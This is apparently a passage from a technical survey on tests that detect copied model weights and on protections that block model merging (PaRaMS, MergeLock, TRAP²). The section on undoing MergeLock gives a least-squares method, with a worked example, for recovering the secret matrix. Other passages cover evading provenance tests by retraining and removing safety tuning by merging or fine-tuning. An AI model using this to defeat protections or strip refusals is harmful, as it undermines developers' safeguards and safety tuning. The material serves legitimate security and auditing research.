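| Test | Reordering hidden units | Rescaling | Rotating the residual stream | Moving normalisation gains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | Fails | Fails | Fails | Weaker | Weights, same architecture |
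| Order test, by weights | Fails | Holds | Fails | Weaker | Weights, same architecture |
| Gate–up test | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weights and sample text |
| Centred signature | Holds | Holds | Fails | Weaker | Weights, same depth and width |
| SELF | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weaker | Attention weights |
| Layer profiles | Holds | Fails | Holds | Weaker | Weights |
| Patterns of activity | Holds | Holds | Probably fails | Holds | Activations on sample text |

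All of these tests need access to both models' internals, so they can't check a model offered only through an interface. Tests that use sample text can also falsely match unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues report that an accuser can choose inputs that make unrelated models look alike under one earlier method, and that another, REEF, often flags independent models as copies.

A copier can also retrain a model to escape detection. In a small test network, Thakur and Khoury could lower a descendant's score to the threshold with only a 1.5% loss in performance, but getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. None of the tests establishes which of two related models came first.

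### Re-encoding as protection

The changes that hide a copy can also stop other people from merging a model. Developers may want to prevent merging to protect their investment, or because merging with a harmful model can undo safety tuning.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) introduced PaRaMS, which reorders the units of each feed-forward layer to put the weights as far as possible from those of the base model. In the attention heads, it multiplies each entry of the queries by a random number and divides the matching entry of the keys by the same number, and does the same with the values and outputs. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which goes further by applying a random invertible matrix to the queries of each head and the compensating matrix to its keys, and a second such pair of matrices to the values and outputs.

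Merging then fails for the same reason that averaging the toy network with its rescaled copy did. If one model's queries are 10 times as large and its keys a tenth as large, averaging it with an unprotected sibling roughly triples the attention scores.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight tasks and merged them in pairs, with one model of each pair protected. These are the average accuracies over all 56 combinations:

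| Protection | Merged directly | Merged after matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – |
| PaRaMS | 10% | 85% |
| MergeLock | 6% | 11% |

Matching reverses PaRaMS almost completely. MergeLock appears to withstand matching, and Wang and colleagues conclude that recovery is infeasible without data or a lot of computation.

Both methods are exact for the models in these experiments, but rotary position embeddings, used in models such as Llama, would allow far fewer transformations of queries and keys.

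#### Whether matching can undo MergeLock

The matching in that experiment searched only for rotations, which cannot undo the stretching that MergeLock also applies to the weights. It reduced the average distance between the protected query and key weights and those of the base model from 270.3 to 237.5. Ordinary fine-tuning had moved these weights by only 0.3.

That last number gives an attacker a way in. Since fine-tuning barely moves the weights, a protected query matrix W′ is close to AW₀, where W₀ is the base model's query matrix and A is the secret matrix. Least squares then gives an estimate of A in one step:

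Â = W′W₀ᵀ(W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose a head's base query weights are (2, 0), fine-tuning changes them to (2, 0.1), and A multiplies by 10. The protected weights are then (20, 1). The formula gives (20·2 + 1·0)/4 = 10, and dividing the protected weights by 10 recovers the fine-tuned weights, (2, 0.1).

The estimate is less exact when fine-tuning also changes the weights along directions the base already uses. If the tuned weights were (2.1, 0.1), the formula would give 10.5 and recover (2, 0.095). The error does not change the model's function, because the attacker multiplies the key weights by the same 10.5. Merging only requires the weights to be close to the base model's coordinates again. In a CLIP head with 64 query entries and a stream of 768 dimensions, the estimate would absorb only about a twelfth of the squared length of a randomly oriented update.

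The estimate works for any invertible A, so it also applies to the attention weights in other defences of this kind. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes one that transforms the attention layers with secret orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections). An attacker normally has what the estimate requires, because merging needs a sibling from the same base, and the sibling's weights can stand in for W₀.

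Even a perfect re-encoding would offer limited protection for safety tuning. The protected model works normally on its own, so anyone can fine-tune it on harmful examples in its new coordinates. Merging the result with the protected model would also work, because both would use the same coordinates.

### Building the fragility into the update

Re-encoding suits full checkpoints but not LoRA adapters, which people usually publish without the base weights. If a developer transforms only the adapter and leaves the base weights frozen, the transformation no longer cancels. When Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with MergeLock in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, the adapters' average accuracy fell from 88% to about 6%, even before merging.

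Their own method, TRAP², uses no symmetry. It trains an update Δ to work at full strength and to fail at any other strength s, by minimising

L(W₀ + Δ) − λ · E[L(W₀ + sΔ)/s]

Here E is an average over random values of s that are not close to 1, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Averaging N adapters gives each a strength of 1/N, so a protected adapter should fail in an ordinary merge.

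The experiments merged one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones. These are average accuracies on eight image tasks, where the CLIP model without any adapter scores 42.5%:

| Setting | Ordinary adapter | TRAP² adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| Merged by TIES | 48.0% | 36.5% |
| Merged by RegMean, which uses task data | 49.1% | 9.5% |
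| Merged, then fine-tuned on task data | 56.9% | 45.5% |

Matching units can't reverse this protection, because the protection doesn't reorder them. The fragility comes from how the model's function changes when its update is scaled. Someone might still get around the protection by keeping the protected update at full strength and adding a small amount of another. The search for the best merging strength included 1.0, but eight updates added at that strength also interfere with one another, so a test that adds just one other update at low strength would be more informative.

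The protection also has a drawback for safety. Farn and colleagues restored a model's refusals by applying only about half of a fine-tuning update, and an update trained with TRAP² would probably break if it were partly applied in this way. The TRAP² experiments measured accuracy on images and mathematics, not refusals. A failed merge that produces nonsense is fairly harmless, but one that loses its refusals and keeps some of its skills could be dangerous.

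### Reading a failed merge or a low score

A MergeLock-protected model has the same function, safety tuning and ancestry as the unprotected original, but merging it with a sibling gives accuracy close to guessing. Someone unaware of the protection might mistake this failure for evidence that the two models' safety training conflicts or that they use different mechanisms. Before drawing either conclusion, one should estimate a general invertible matrix for each head and try the merge again. With TRAP², merging fails even when the models are correctly matched, so a second failure would not show that the models are unrelated.

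A low similarity score can also have several causes. Zhang and colleagues list scores from an earlier method that compares the direction of all the weights at once. CodeLlama and Llemma scored about 0.01 against Llama 2, although nobody had disguised them. The order test of Zhu and colleagues detected both relationships with very high confidence, so fine-tuning had not erased the resemblance. Comparing all the weights as one list fails even if a descendant only adds words to its vocabulary, which may explain some of these scores.

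A high p-value has the same limitation, because a shuffled copy can produce one as easily as an unrelated model can. It means only that the test found no evidence against independent starts. A tester who gets a low score should fold the normalisation gains into the weights, match the residual streams, and repeat the comparison layer by layer in case only part of the model was copied.

The right threshold depends on what the result is for. A lenient threshold makes sense in a recall, because a false positive leads to one unnecessary retest, while a false negative leaves a flawed model in use. An accusation of copying needs a much stricter threshold. Re-encoding a model to protect it also makes it harder to find in a later recall. The developer could avoid this by giving the secret matrices and permutations to an auditor.
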